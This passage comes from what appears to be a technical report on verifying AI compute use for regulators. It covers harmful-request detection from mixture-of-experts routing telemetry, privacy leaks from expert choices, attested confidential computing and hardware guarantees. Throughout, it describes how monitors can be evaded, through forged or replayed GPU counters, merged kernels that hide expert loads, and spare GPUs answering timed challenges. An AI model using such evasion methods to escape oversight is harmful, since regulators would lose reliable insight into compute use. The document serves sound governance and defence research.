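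Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. At the StrongREJECT rates, RouteScan would correctly flag about 830 requests and wrongly flag about 38,000, so only 2% of its alarms would be right. At the AdvBench rates, about 31% of its alarms would be right. At the HarmBench rates, it would wrongly flag about 225,000 requests a day.

Filters that read the text can raise far fewer false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, notes that an earlier filter refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its use. The paper's newer filter refuses 0.05%, or 500 requests in a million, and some of those refusals are presumably correct. A false alarm from RouteScan does less immediate harm because it triggers a later review instead of blocking the user. But a reviewer would probably have to read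 the conversation to tell whether the alarm was justified, and at the StrongREJECT rates, 98% of the conversations reviewed would be innocent.

### Where the thread counts come from

Lv and colleagues describe RouteScan's readings as hardware telemetry, but the thread counts are launch dimensions, which the software specifies when it starts a kernel. They show how much work the software asked for, unlike readings from a physical sensor such as a power meter, which depend on the work the chip actually does.

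RouteScan also works only if the company follows the auditing rules and reports honestly, which Lv and colleagues assume it does. A company that wanted to hide harmful use could leave out requests or send counts from harmless ones. If the regulator trusts the company's reports, the company could instead run an ordinary text classifier on its own servers and report the results, which would probably be more accurate. RouteScan's advantage is that the regulator can choose the detector and later run a better one on the same records, without receiving the text.

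RouteScan's signal also depends on how the serving software runs the experts. The simplest method runs them one after another in a loop, each with its own kernels. Hugging Face's *Experts backends*, a guide to a popular library for running models, describes this loop as a reference version. For larger inputs on a GPU, the guide rates merging the experts into one operation as the best method.

Merging the experts' work into one kernel can remove each expert's load from the launch records. PyTorch's *Accelerating MoE’s with a Triton Persistent Cache-Aware Grouped GEMM Kernel* (2025) describes a merged kernel that always launches 132 blocks on an H100, regardless of the workload. It trained a DeepSeek model up to 2.62 times faster than a loop over the experts. In a similar kernel from NVIDIA's *core.inference.moe.vllm_fused_moe*, the launch size depends on the expected total number of tokens.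 With either kernel, a ten-token prompt that sends each token to two of four experts would produce the same launch whether the experts received 9, 4, 7 and 0 tokens or 2, 8, 3 and 7.

NVIDIA's *MoE as Dense GEMM* describes a more extreme method, in which the GPU runs every expert on every token and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. In a model that uses 8 of 256 experts per token, this wastes about 97% of the arithmetic. But when 64 to 208 tokens go through the layer at once, reading the weights takes most of the time anyway, and the method is up to 12% faster than NVIDIA's usual one. Because the GPU reads every expert's weights regardless of the text, measuring the memory traffic to each expert wouldn't reveal the router's choices either.

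Lv and colleagues recorded separate kernel calls for each expert, so their tests evidently didn't cover merged kernels. With most merged kernels, a monitor could still recover the loads by instrumenting the GPU code to count reads of each expert's weights. This would be slower and more intrusive than tracing kernel launches.

The serving software could also log the router's choices. NVIDIA's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB) in SGLang* describes such a log in SGLang, a widely used serving program. Engineers use the log to spread work evenly over GPUs, and it can record anything from the experts chosen for each token to averages over many passes. Because it is a software log, the company could falsify it as easily as launch records.

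Busy servers complicate the method further. SGLang's count for a pass covers every user in the batch, whereas RouteScan needs a separate count for each request. SGLang can also copy busy experts and move experts between GPUs as traffic changes, so a monitor would need an up-to-date map to match each kernel to its expert. If the start of a prompt is already in the key-value cache from an earlier request, the GPU can skip those tokens, and the new counts won't include their experts.

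### What the counts reveal about users

Lv and colleagues tested whether someone with RouteScan's data could reconstruct the prompt. They turned synthetic clinical notes into medical questions and trained an attacker to recover the questions from the expert totals. The reconstructions had little in common with the originals. None contained the correct name, date, age or other exact detail, and an AI judge found no exact private fact in any of the 54 it examined.

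Lv and colleagues also tried to infer broader facts directly. When tested on kinds of scenario left out of training, their attempts to identify severe or recent conditions did no better than chance. Identifying cancer-related questions worked somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.75. They acknowledge that this leak is weak.

MoEcho's results are much less reassuring than RouteScan's, though both used the same kind of data. Ding and colleagues studied side channels, which are physical or timing effects of a computation that reveal something about it. They trained a classifier to pick a patient's illness from a list of 116 using only the expert totals for the prompt, a task where guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. The classifier was right 99.9% of the time for short, fixed-format health records on DeepSeek-V2 Lite, and 56.5% of the time for short free-form prompts. Accuracy on the fixed-format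 records was still 99.8% when Ding and colleagues estimated the totals from a GPU profiler's thread counts.

The leak was smaller in a model with only four experts per layer, where accuracy on free-form prompts was below 10%.

The two sets of results are compatible because the attackers had different tasks. Lv and colleagues' attacker had to reconstruct an unknown prompt, while Ding and colleagues' only had to choose from a list, which takes less than 7 bits of information. That choice is easier still when the records share a fixed format, because little besides the private details differs between them. So a failed attempt to reconstruct the text doesn't show that private facts can't be inferred from the totals.

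### Totals and individual tokens

Records of which experts process each token reveal far more than totals do. Decoding handles one token of each answer at a time, so an observer can link the experts to a particular token. From such records, Ding and colleagues recovered 93.6% of the tokens in DeepSeek-V2 Lite's answers to a set of general prompts. They recovered 82.5% when they inferred the experts through a GPU side channel. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 86% when they trained on one subject and tested on another.

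Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied how much text someone could recover if they already had records of which experts processed each token. They ran GPT-OSS-20b, which has 24 layers and sends each token through 4 of 32 experts in each layer, on 100 million tokens of web text. They recorded the experts used and trained a second model to turn the records back into text. On new passages of 32 tokens, the second model recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that treated each token separately recovered 63.1%, so the surrounding tokens helped considerably.

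The model's expert choices could carry enough information to identify each token. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts out of 32, so the choice in one layer can carry up to about 15.1 bits, or 363 bits per token over 24 layers. The real amount is smaller because the router selects some combinations more often than others and the choices in different layers partly overlap. Nuriyev and Kulp used the actual choices to calculate a tighter upper limit of 206 bits, still far more than the 17.6 bits needed to pick one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088.

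Nuriyev and Kulp did not test passages of hundreds or thousands of tokens, or a decoder trained on one model and used on another. For their main result, they also assumed records of expert choices from every layer. Replacing some of the recorded experts with random ones reduced accuracy but didn't prevent reconstruction. They conclude that companies should protect per-token expert choices as carefully as the text itself.

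Some serving software can already export these records. According to vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay*, vLLM can return the experts used for each token along with the answer, for use in reinforcement learning, and this reduces throughput by only about 2%. A regulator could ask for the same records, but they would reveal almost as much as the conversations themselves.

Adding up the choices removes much of this information. In the ten-token example, the loads of 9, 4, 7 and 0 imply that three tokens went to experts 1 and 2, six to experts 1 and 3, and one to experts 2 and 3. But they don't show which tokens these were, and there are

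10! ÷ (3! × 6! × 1!) = 840

possible arrangements. A per-token record would leave only one.

This protection does little for short prompts, because the totals for a one-token prompt are the same as its per-token record. Each additional layer also gives another set of totals for the same tokens, which rules out some arrangements. An attacker who wants to know only the subject of a prompt may not need the order of its tokens. Longer prompts aren't always safer. In MoEcho's free-form tests on DeepSeek-V2 Lite, the classifier identified the illness in 68.8% of long prompts and 56.5% of short ones.

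Totals over thousands of users' requests would protect each user's privacy much better than readings of single requests, but they couldn't show which request was harmful. They might in principle show whether harmful use was becoming more common, but if only one request in 1,000 is harmful, its effect on the totals would probably be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in what people ask about. NVML's averages for a whole GPU are coarser still. They are enough to separate most training from inference, but they contain almost no information about the text.

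### Leaks about the training data

Expert loads can also expose people whose data a company used to train its model. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could tell if a particular text was used to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on a smaller collection. If a hospital had fine-tuned a model on patient records, a correct guess could reveal that someone had been a patient there.

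The attacker already had the model's output probabilities, which were often enough to identify training texts. In a test with OLMoE and scientific papers, the attacker used them to identify 86.9% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. Adding the average expert loads for each text raised the detection rate to 95.3%. The loads improved detection in all nine combinations of model and subject, by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Counts of the chosen experts worked about as well as the router's exact probabilities.

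Tan and colleagues then tried to protect the training data by adding random noise to the loads. Heavy noise reduced the attacker's gain from 8.4 percentage points to 1.6, but also lowered the correlation between the published loads and the real ones to 0.59. They tried two other methods, leaving out some loads and rounding them, and found no setting that blocked the leak while keeping the readings accurate. A regulator using RouteScan would face the same tradeoff, although nobody has measured how much noise RouteScan's detector could tolerate.

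### What "privacy-preserving" can mean

RouteScan is "privacy-preserving" in the weakest sense of the term, which is that no text leaves the company. A scheme that exported the experts used for each token would also meet this standard, even though someone could reconstruct most of a short passage from that data.

Lv and colleagues make a stronger claim, that particular attacks have failed, and call their result a "bounded empirical privacy guarantee". Failed attacks are useful evidence, but a later attacker may have more data, use a better decoder or try to infer something easier. In Nuriyev and Kulp's work, a better decoder raised accuracy from 63% to 91% on the same kind of records.

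None of this research proves a limit on what anyone can learn from expert loads, whatever method they use. Such a proof would be the strongest claim, but it would have to allow the system to reveal whether each request is harmful, since that is the system's purpose. The regulator needs the loads to make that judgment, and with suitable training examples it could use the same loads to look for prompts about an illness, or perhaps about a political party.

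The company could avoid this by running the detector itself and sending the regulator only the scores. That would reveal much less about users, but the regulator would have no loads to check the scores against.

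## Why the readings depend on the host

Raw readings would give a regulator more to check than a detector's scores would. But the regulator would still have to trust the operator that sent them, because the operator controls most of the path from the chip to the regulator.

### From the counter to the verifier

Suppose a verifier asks how busy the tensor cores of an NVIDIA GPU are. The reading goes through six stages:

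| Stage | What happens | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counter | Circuits on the chip count events | NVIDIA designs the circuits, but privileged software on the host can reset the count |
| Firmware | Built-in software manages the GPU's hardware | NVIDIA |
| Driver | Software on the host sets up the counters and fetches the results | NVIDIA writes it; the operator installs it |
| Operating system | Controls which programs can use the driver | The operator |
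| Tool | Turns counts into metrics and saves them | The operator, who starts and configures it |
| Delivery | The results travel to the verifier | The operator, until they leave the site |

The operator has the least influence over the firmware. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), these GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware prevents anyone from changing it until the next reset.

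Genuine firmware doesn't guarantee genuine readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. They add that even the H100 has no sealed log, a record of its activity that the host can't change. The H100 can sign a statement of its identity and configuration, but a valid signature doesn't show that later utilization figures are genuine.

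If the profiling tool signed its output, the verifier could detect later changes to the file, but not changes the operator had made to the numbers before they reached the tool.

Many servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. Technicians can use it to read a GPU's temperature and performance counters without going through the main operating system. But the technicians work for the operator, so these readings have much the same weakness.

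### When the operator is unwilling

All the tools described so far run with the operator's permission. Some load libraries into the operator's programs, and the others get their readings from the operator's driver, operating system or serving software.

An unwilling operator can therefore withhold readings or alter them. Withheld readings at least leave a gap, but altered ones needn't.

Comparing the tools' readings with each other is a weak check. NVML, DCGM and Nsight Compute all rely on the same driver on the same host, so someone who controls that host could make them all report the same false readings. A verifier would learn more by comparing the readings with something the operator doesn't control.

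### Why NVIDIA restricts the counters

NVIDIA lets only some of a machine's users read the counters. The restriction dates from 2018, when *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) described practical side-channel attacks on GPUs, including ways to identify the websites another person was visiting and to time their keystrokes. Tenable's entry for the vulnerability, *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), describes a leak of application data through the GPU's performance counters. An attacker needed local access to the machine to exploit the leak, which the entry rates as medium severity.

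NVIDIA responded with a security notice in November 2018, and its later drivers let only administrators use the counters by default. Other users who try to profile a GPU get an error message, which NVIDIA explains in *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*. According to NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*, the restriction also applies to CUPTI and Nsight Compute because they need the counters.

The newer R610 driver has more precise permissions. An administrator can allow a particular user to profile only their own work, to profile a whole GPU, or to collect hardware traces from a whole GPU. Each permission applies to every GPU the user can already access, and an administrator can't limit it to one of them.

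An operator could use these permissions to give a verifier's account access to the counters without making the verifier an administrator. That would reduce the risk to the operator, but its administrators could still withdraw the permission or replace the driver. The restrictions protect users from each other, but they don't give a verifier the protection it needs from the administrator.

### What tenants, cloud providers and regulators can read

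Many AI developers rent GPUs from a cloud provider, which makes them *tenants*. The hardware readings a tenant can access depend on how it rents the GPUs.

A tenant that rents a virtual machine often gets administrator rights inside it and exclusive use of whole GPUs. *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users*, a help page from the cloud provider Crusoe, shows how such a tenant can give the machine's non-administrator users access to an H100's performance counters. The tenant can then profile its own work in detail, but not the host or other tenants' machines.

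Some tenants can measure less than others, depending on how the provider sets up the host. In a container, which shares the host's operating system, a tenant can read the hardware counters only if the provider allows it. Some providers also divide a GPU into virtual ones. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for Nsight Compute warns that the tool can't measure NVLink traffic on a virtual GPU, and that its readings become inaccurate if the virtual machine still has no license after 20 minutes.

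The cloud provider controls the hypervisor, the management controller, the power supply and the network. In ordinary operation, it can also read the memory of a tenant's virtual machine and GPU. But a provider that gives a tenant a whole GPU normally gives the tenant control of the driver too. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that in this arrangement, only the NVIDIA driver inside the tenant's virtual machine has access to the GPU. The provider therefore can't run NVML on the host to find out what the GPU is doing. If it collects the readings through software in the virtual machine, it relies on a system that the tenant administers.

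A remote regulator can't read any of this directly. It receives what the tenant or the provider sends.

### What confidential computing protects

Tenants who don't want a cloud provider to read their memory can use confidential computing, which runs their work in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches on Intel CPUs. SGX protects a single program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which is easier to use but requires the tenant to trust more software. With TDX or AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory and prevents the hypervisor from reading it.

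NVIDIA extends this protection to the GPU, starting with the Hopper generation. It needs a CPU with TDX or AMD's technology, and works roughly as follows:

1. The operator turns on confidential mode and restarts the GPU, which checks its firmware's signature.
2. The driver in the protected virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret key.
3. The GPU supplies a signed attestation report, which the tenant checks to confirm that the hardware, firmware and settings are the expected ones.
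4. The tenant's programs run. Whenever data has to move to the GPU, the driver encrypts it and places it in a shared area of main memory, from which the GPU copies and decrypts it.
5. The system clears the GPU's state before it shuts down the virtual machine.

Anyone who taps the connection between the CPU and GPU gets only encrypted data. The encryption changes with every message, so the same data looks different each time. On servers with several Hopper GPUs, the GPUs send each other unencrypted data over NVLink, but Blackwell GPUs encrypt that traffic too.

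A virtual machine can also prove which software it started with. While the virtual machine loads, the CPU calculates a hash of its contents, and the attestation report includes that hash. A verifier who has inspected the software can hash it the same way and compare the results. If the hashes match and the report's signature is valid, the virtual machine started with that software.

### Counters in confidential mode

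Counter readings can reveal something about the data a program is processing, so chip makers have had to decide who may read them in confidential mode, and their decisions differ.

In confidential computing mode, NVIDIA turns off the performance counters, even for software inside the protected virtual machine, and limits the management controller to basic information about the card's health. Developers who need to profile their code can use a mode called CC-DevTools, which keeps the encryption but makes the counters available. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU in this mode is clearly identifiable and fails attestation, so a tenant can't mistake it for a fully protected one. Some tools may not support developer mode, since profiling in any confidential computing mode is listed as unsupported in the known issues for Nsight Compute.

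Some coarse readings are still available in confidential mode. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) recorded GPU utilization on an H100 with the mode on and off. So software in a protected virtual machine can probably still collect some of the telemetry that classifiers use, although nobody seems to have tested a classifier on telemetry collected this way.

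Under Intel's TDX specification (Intel, 2025), a protected virtual machine can profile itself if the hypervisor gives it performance counters when creating it. The virtual machine can then use PEBS too. Intel recommends PEBS over interrupts here because an untrusted host could delay, drop or fake interrupts, whereas the CPU itself writes PEBS records.

The hypervisor can still restrict which events the virtual machine counts by supplying a list of permitted ones. If software in the virtual machine tries to count a forbidden event, the request appears to succeed, but the counter stays off. A verifier's monitor could therefore read zero cache misses either because there were none or because the host had blocked the count. The verifier would have to test each counter on a task with a known result before relying on it.

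The host can measure very little about a TDX virtual machine. Two counters that show how long a CPU core has been active keep running while the virtual machine runs, unless the virtual machine has its own counters. Telemetry that bypasses the operating system is off by default, and Intel warns that turning it on may leak information. In TDX's debug mode, the host can read and change the virtual machine's memory, but Intel calls a virtual machine in this mode untrusted "by nature", and the attestation report shows that the mode is on.

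AMD left the counters open to the host for longer. In October 2024, it acknowledged in *Performance Counter Side Channel* that none of its versions of confidential computing protected them. Researchers had found that a malicious hypervisor could monitor the counters while a protected virtual machine ran and potentially recover the machine's data. They identified 228 such counters, according to TU Graz, where some of them work. Cloud providers could have switched the counters off, but used them to monitor their own systems. AMD planned a fix for its Zen 5 processors and confirmed in a later bulletin, *SNPeek*, that it had introduced the fix.

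### What confidential mode costs

For a model that stays in memory, the slowdown is small. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on Intel CPUs and found that TDX and SGX reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased the time per token by less than 20%. When they spread the work over two CPUs in the same server, the overhead with TDX rose to 12–24%, partly because the hardware must also encrypt data moving between the CPUs. On H100 GPUs, throughput fell by 4–8%, and the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew.

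The GPU penalty is low because the GPU computes at nearly full speed, and most of the overhead comes from communication with the CPU. In the Llama example from earlier sections, decode moves little more than token IDs between the two, but loading the model requires encrypting and decrypting all 16 GB of weights.

Martínez Ibarra and colleagues tested a server with one H100 that had to load models often because it switched between three, each with 7 to 8 billion weights. Throughput was 45–70% higher with confidential mode off. When requests had to finish within 40 seconds, the server met the deadline for about 70% of them with confidential mode off and 50% with it on.

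A company that serves the same model all day could therefore use confidential computing fairly cheaply.

### Attested software in place of counters

A verifier can't get both working performance counters and a passing attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU. The counters work in ordinary mode, but the operator can alter the readings. Full confidential computing mode lets the verifier confirm which software is running, but that software can't read the counters.

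If a verifier can be sure of the software, though, it may not need the counters. The operator and the verifier could agree on a serving program with a built-in monitor that records the model's activity directly. Attestation would show that the operator was running the agreed program, and the hardware would stop the host from changing the monitor's memory.

Tinfoil, a confidential computing company, and Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tried something like this in 2026. The account of the test comes from two of Tinfoil's own staff, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Pour Demain has been interested in the approach since at least Tlaie and Farrell (2025), who argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators need to examine a model's internals to uncover hidden risks.

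They call their setup a verifiable clean room. The company that owns the model supplies the weights and the program that runs them, and the auditor supplies the test. The program and the test run inside a protected virtual machine, and attestation lets each party check that only the agreed software is there. The weights stay inside, and the auditor receives only the agreed results. Pour Demain's design includes controls on what data may leave. These controls matter because, as the previous section showed, even records of which experts a model used can reveal a lot.

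The test used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs. The auditor used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies a model's activations as each layer runs. Noema's monitor would need this kind of access to interpret a model after finding it in memory, but here the auditor got it through the serving software and did not have to search memory.

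Copying activations made confidential mode more expensive. vLLM normally uses CUDA graphs, but a graph repeats only the GPU's work, so the Python code that copies the activations wouldn't run. vllm-lens therefore turns the graphs off. The CPU then has to launch every operation separately, and in confidential mode each exchange with the GPU has an added cost. For GLM-5.1, confidential mode added 6.7% to the running time in normal serving and 33.4% with vllm-lens. More detailed timings, apparently from another model, show where the increase comes from:

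| Setup | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA graphs on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| CUDA graphs off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| CUDA graphs off, vllm-lens on | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The rows also differ a great deal, although McCann-Sayles and Verma emphasize the last column. Turning off the graphs made the model about 3.6 times slower even in ordinary mode. Running it with vllm-lens in confidential mode took nearly five times as long as serving it without either. That slowdown is acceptable for an audit lasting a few hours, but not for monitoring every request. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the graphs off only for the layers under examination, which should help, but nobody had built this yet.

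The account reports running times but no findings about GLM-5.1 itself, and it doesn't mention the model's developer taking part. It is good evidence that the method works technically, but not that a company would trust the method with secret weights.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested one of Google's proprietary models in a protected environment. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Google couldn't read the test questions, and the evaluators couldn't read the model's weights. But the test ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators depended on hardware that Google operated to keep their questions secret from Google.

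### What attestation leaves open

Attestation covers only the machines that take part in it. An operator with 10,000 GPUs could run the agreed software on eight of them and different software on the rest. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that auditors can know they are testing the correct weights. A verifier would also want to know that customers get the same weights, which would require the servers that answer customers to run attested software too, and that software to check the weights against a published hash. This check could detect a retrained copy, which counter readings could not.

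The operator must also keep cooperating for the readings to continue, because confidential computing doesn't prevent a host from cutting off the network or the power. NVIDIA lists these among the attacks it doesn't protect against.

Sophisticated physical attacks are also on that list. This may be reasonable when a tenant wants protection from a large cloud provider's software and staff, but it is a bigger problem when the verifier suspects the operator, who owns the building and can spend months with the hardware. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's protections, and have also broken NVIDIA's at low cost. They therefore doubt that confidential computing can secure readings against a well-resourced opponent.

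### When the cloud provider is the verifier

The situation is different if the cloud provider is checking the tenant, perhaps to enforce its own terms of use or because a law requires it to report large training runs. The verifier then controls the host. The Rahman and Tajdari study treats this as a separate case, in which the tenant controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. The tenant can try to make training look like something else, but it can't alter the readings.

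How well a provider can inspect a workload depends on who runs the driver. If the provider offers containers on machines it administers, it runs the driver itself, and NVML readings are reasonably trustworthy. If the tenant has its own virtual machine and a whole GPU, the tenant runs the driver. The provider must then rely on the management controller, the power supply and the network, or inspect the tenant's memory, which customers would probably regard as a serious intrusion.

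Confidential computing removes much of what the provider can still observe. The provider can no longer read the tenant's memory, and the management controller reports little more than the card's health. A provider looking for hidden work could have used the AMD counters that worried the researchers in Graz, but AMD now gives tenants a way to protect those counters. A provider could respond by requiring large customers to include an attested monitor in their virtual machines, but the customers would have to agree.

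A single provider also sees only what runs on its own machines, so a developer could divide its training among several providers and keep each share below a reporting threshold. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that regulators could detect this, but only if every provider can reliably recognize training on its machines and, presumably, reports what it finds. A provider may be reluctant to look closely, because a developer that rents thousands of GPUs is a valuable customer.

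None of this helps when a developer operates its own data centers, because no independent company controls the host. Rahman and Tajdari set out two minimum conditions for relying on telemetry in that case: the operator must not be able to switch off or alter the readings, and must not be able to send the verifier fabricated ones. They conclude that software can't guarantee either condition, which leaves tamper-resistant hardware or measurements from outside the machine.

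## Measurements that do not rely on the host's word

Researchers have explored three ways for a verifier to get evidence that the operator's host can't fake: the chip could sign its own readings, the verifier could give the GPU timed tasks, or a probe could measure the GPU's power draw. None of these works entirely without the operator. Signed readings need modified chips, timed tasks need permission to run programs, and a probe needs access to the building.

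### Readings that the chip protects

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that detects training from NVML telemetry with 98.2% accuracy, but it is only as reliable as the readings it receives. An operator could make the driver return false values, replay readings from a benign job, or replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference. Rahman and Tajdari propose a safeguard against each.

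To prevent false counter values, the chip would need a tamper-resistant read path. The monitoring program would read the counters from a place the operator's software can't change, such as a protected area of the GPU's firmware, instead of through the driver.

To prevent substitution and replay, the telemetry would have to be signed and fresh. A key built into the chip would sign the readings so that nobody could alter them on the way to the verifier. Old readings would still have valid signatures, so the verifier would also send a new random number, called a nonce, for the chip to include in the message it signs. Readings recorded earlier couldn't contain that number.

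The verifier would also need attestation of the monitoring software. The attestation would have to cover the main program, the classifier's learned parameters, and the code that converts readings into features, because changing any of them could turn an alarm into a clean result.

Chips on the market have some of these parts, such as NVIDIA's signed firmware and attestation reports, but these don't protect the counter readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write that tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist.

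NVIDIA might be able to make its GPUs sign their readings without new hardware. In *Part II* of a report on verifying how people use AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that an NVIDIA GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processor cores that manage the chip, some of which can access everything in it. A firmware update might therefore be enough. However, only NVIDIA could issue the update, and outsiders would have trouble checking what closed firmware on a closed chip does. On chips without suitable protection, an attacker can also make the chip accept unauthorized firmware by disturbing the voltage while it checks a signature.

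Signed readings would also require the verifier to trust the chip maker. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of verification features built into chips. In an agreement between the US and China, for example, China might not trust readings signed by a chip that an American company designed.

### A separate processor for checking the rules

Petrie and Aarne propose adding a small *guarantee processor* to collect data about an accelerator's work and check it against agreed rules, and a *secure enclosure* to protect the hardware from tampering. They call the combination a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It is flexible because the parties could update the rules if enough of them approved.

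The guarantee processor could draw on five sources of data, each with its own difficulty:

| Source | What it could show | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU memory | The state of the work, including a model's architecture | A tampered machine might supply false contents to a device that reads the memory from outside |
| Instructions | Which kernels the host sends to the GPU | Helps only if the GPU really runs them |
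| Network traffic | How accelerators share a large job | Doesn't cover work that stays inside one accelerator |
| Performance counters | Operations, memory traffic and traffic between chips | The GPU has to report them honestly |
| Power | The type of work, and unusual activity | Gives much less detail than the other sources |

Power readings are hard to falsify without physically modifying the hardware, so a guarantee processor could use them to check the other readings. The more independent sources the processor uses, the more readings a cheater has to falsify.

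A separate processor is easier to trust than a whole GPU because it can be small and simple, and its designers could publish the complete design without revealing a GPU maker's secrets. Inspectors could then scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the design. An accelerator could carry three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority's decision. The checks would run on the device and only a signed certificate would have to leave it, so an operator could prove that it had followed a rule without handing over its counter readings or weights.

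If the verifier only wants to check past work, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering that inspectors can find later. If the operator promises not to do something in the future, the enclosure also has to disable the accelerator before an attacker gets through. One design embeds a conductive mesh in the enclosure and measures the mesh's electrical resistance, which changes if someone breaks it. Cooling complicates this, because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the enclosure. Companies already sell small security devices with strong enclosures. In April 2025, four of these had the highest rating under a US standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably break the best enclosures available.

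In their strongest design, the guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data enters and leaves the accelerator. It can observe all the traffic without trusting the accelerator's reports, and it can encrypt outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can take part in a job. For an H100, they estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take computing power equal to about 3% of the GPU's, while encrypting only the traffic that leaves over the slower PCIe connection would take about 0.5%. This is one attraction of putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which carries the slower traffic. Data centers can also replace the network card without replacing the GPU.

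Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to build flexHEGs into all its leading designs. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. They wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but even if a manufacturer had started when their report came out in April 2025, the fastest schedule would have ended in late 2028. They therefore also consider retrofits, such as a device in a spare PCIe slot or a replacement network card. These would be quicker to deploy but easier to disconnect or deceive, and somebody would have to enter the data center to install them. The prototype they describe measures power from outside the chip.

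### Timed tasks

Monfared and colleagues assume that the operator may have tampered with both the host and the GPU, so their verifier sends the GPU a task instead of relying on reported readings. It times the response with its own clock and checks the answer. A compromised host can delay an answer but can't make the GPU calculate faster, so a quick, correct answer is evidence that the GPU had spare capacity. A slow one suggests that it was busy with something else.

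They designed four kinds of task, which load different parts of the GPU:

| Task | What the GPU has to do | What slows the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Try inputs to a hash function until one gives a result below a target | Other work that uses the memory or the general arithmetic units |
| Repeated squaring | Square a large number again and again, using each result in the next step | Other work on the general arithmetic units |
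| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large matrices, again as part of a search | Other work on the tensor cores, which do most of a language model's arithmetic |
| Memory check | Hash random data that the verifier placed in GPU memory earlier | Moving that data out to make room for something else |

A single search tells the verifier very little because the GPU may get lucky. If each try succeeds with probability p, the GPU needs 1/p tries on average, but the standard deviation of the time it takes is about as large as the average. Averaging n answers reduces the relative error to 1/√n. Suppose a hidden job makes answers take 20% longer. To make that difference three times as large as the error, the verifier would need

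n = (3 ÷ 0.2)² = 225 answers.

Repeated squaring takes a much more predictable time, so a few answers might be enough.

For the matrix task, Monfared and colleagues used matrices with 32,768 numbers on each side. One multiplication takes about 70 trillion operations. Instead of repeating them, the verifier can use a shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm. If the GPU returns C as the product A × B, the verifier picks a random vector v and checks that C × v equals A × (B × v). A wrong C passes each check at most half the time, so at most 1 in 32 wrong answers would pass five checks. The five checks together need about a two-thousandth of the arithmetic in the original multiplication.

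Monfared and colleagues ran the tasks alongside language models on two NVIDIA GPUs, the small T4 and the H100. On the T4, a model using 2 GB of memory delayed the search answers moderately, and one using 9 GB delayed them more. The matrix task on the H100 showed the same pattern.

The memory check gave the clearest result. The verifier filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and later had the GPU hash it. If the data was in the host's memory, the GPU had to fetch it over a much slower connection, and the hash took over 350 milliseconds longer. A 72-billion-parameter model needed so much memory that some of the random data had to be kept in the host's memory, and the delay was easy to see.

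The search, squaring and matrix tasks run continuously, so they use power and noticeably slow the GPU's real work. The memory check runs at random moments, about once a minute on average, and hardly slows anything, but it takes up memory. On an 80 GB H100, 60 GB of random data leaves 20 GB. The 8-billion-weight Llama model from earlier sections would just fit, with about 4 GB left for all its users' key-value caches. No company would want to run a busy server that way, so the check seems better suited to GPUs that an operator has promised to leave idle or use only for small jobs.

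A slow answer also shows only that a GPU is busy, not what it is doing. If the GPU is serving declared users, the verifier would have to know how much delay that work should cause. Monfared and colleagues don't set a threshold between normal and suspicious delays or give rates for false alarms or missed jobs.

The verifier must also be sure which GPU answered. Monfared and colleagues suggest identifying the GPU model by its rounding errors, which differ slightly between models. But two H100s make the same errors, so an operator could use a spare H100 to answer for a busy one. The researchers accept this limitation. A verifier could reduce the problem by challenging every GPU at the same moment. In the memory check, it could also give each GPU different data, so that a spare would have room for only one GPU's 60 GB.

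The operator has to let the verifier's tasks run and keep the connection open. It can refuse at any time, but the verifier will notice when the answers stop.

### A probe on the supply cable

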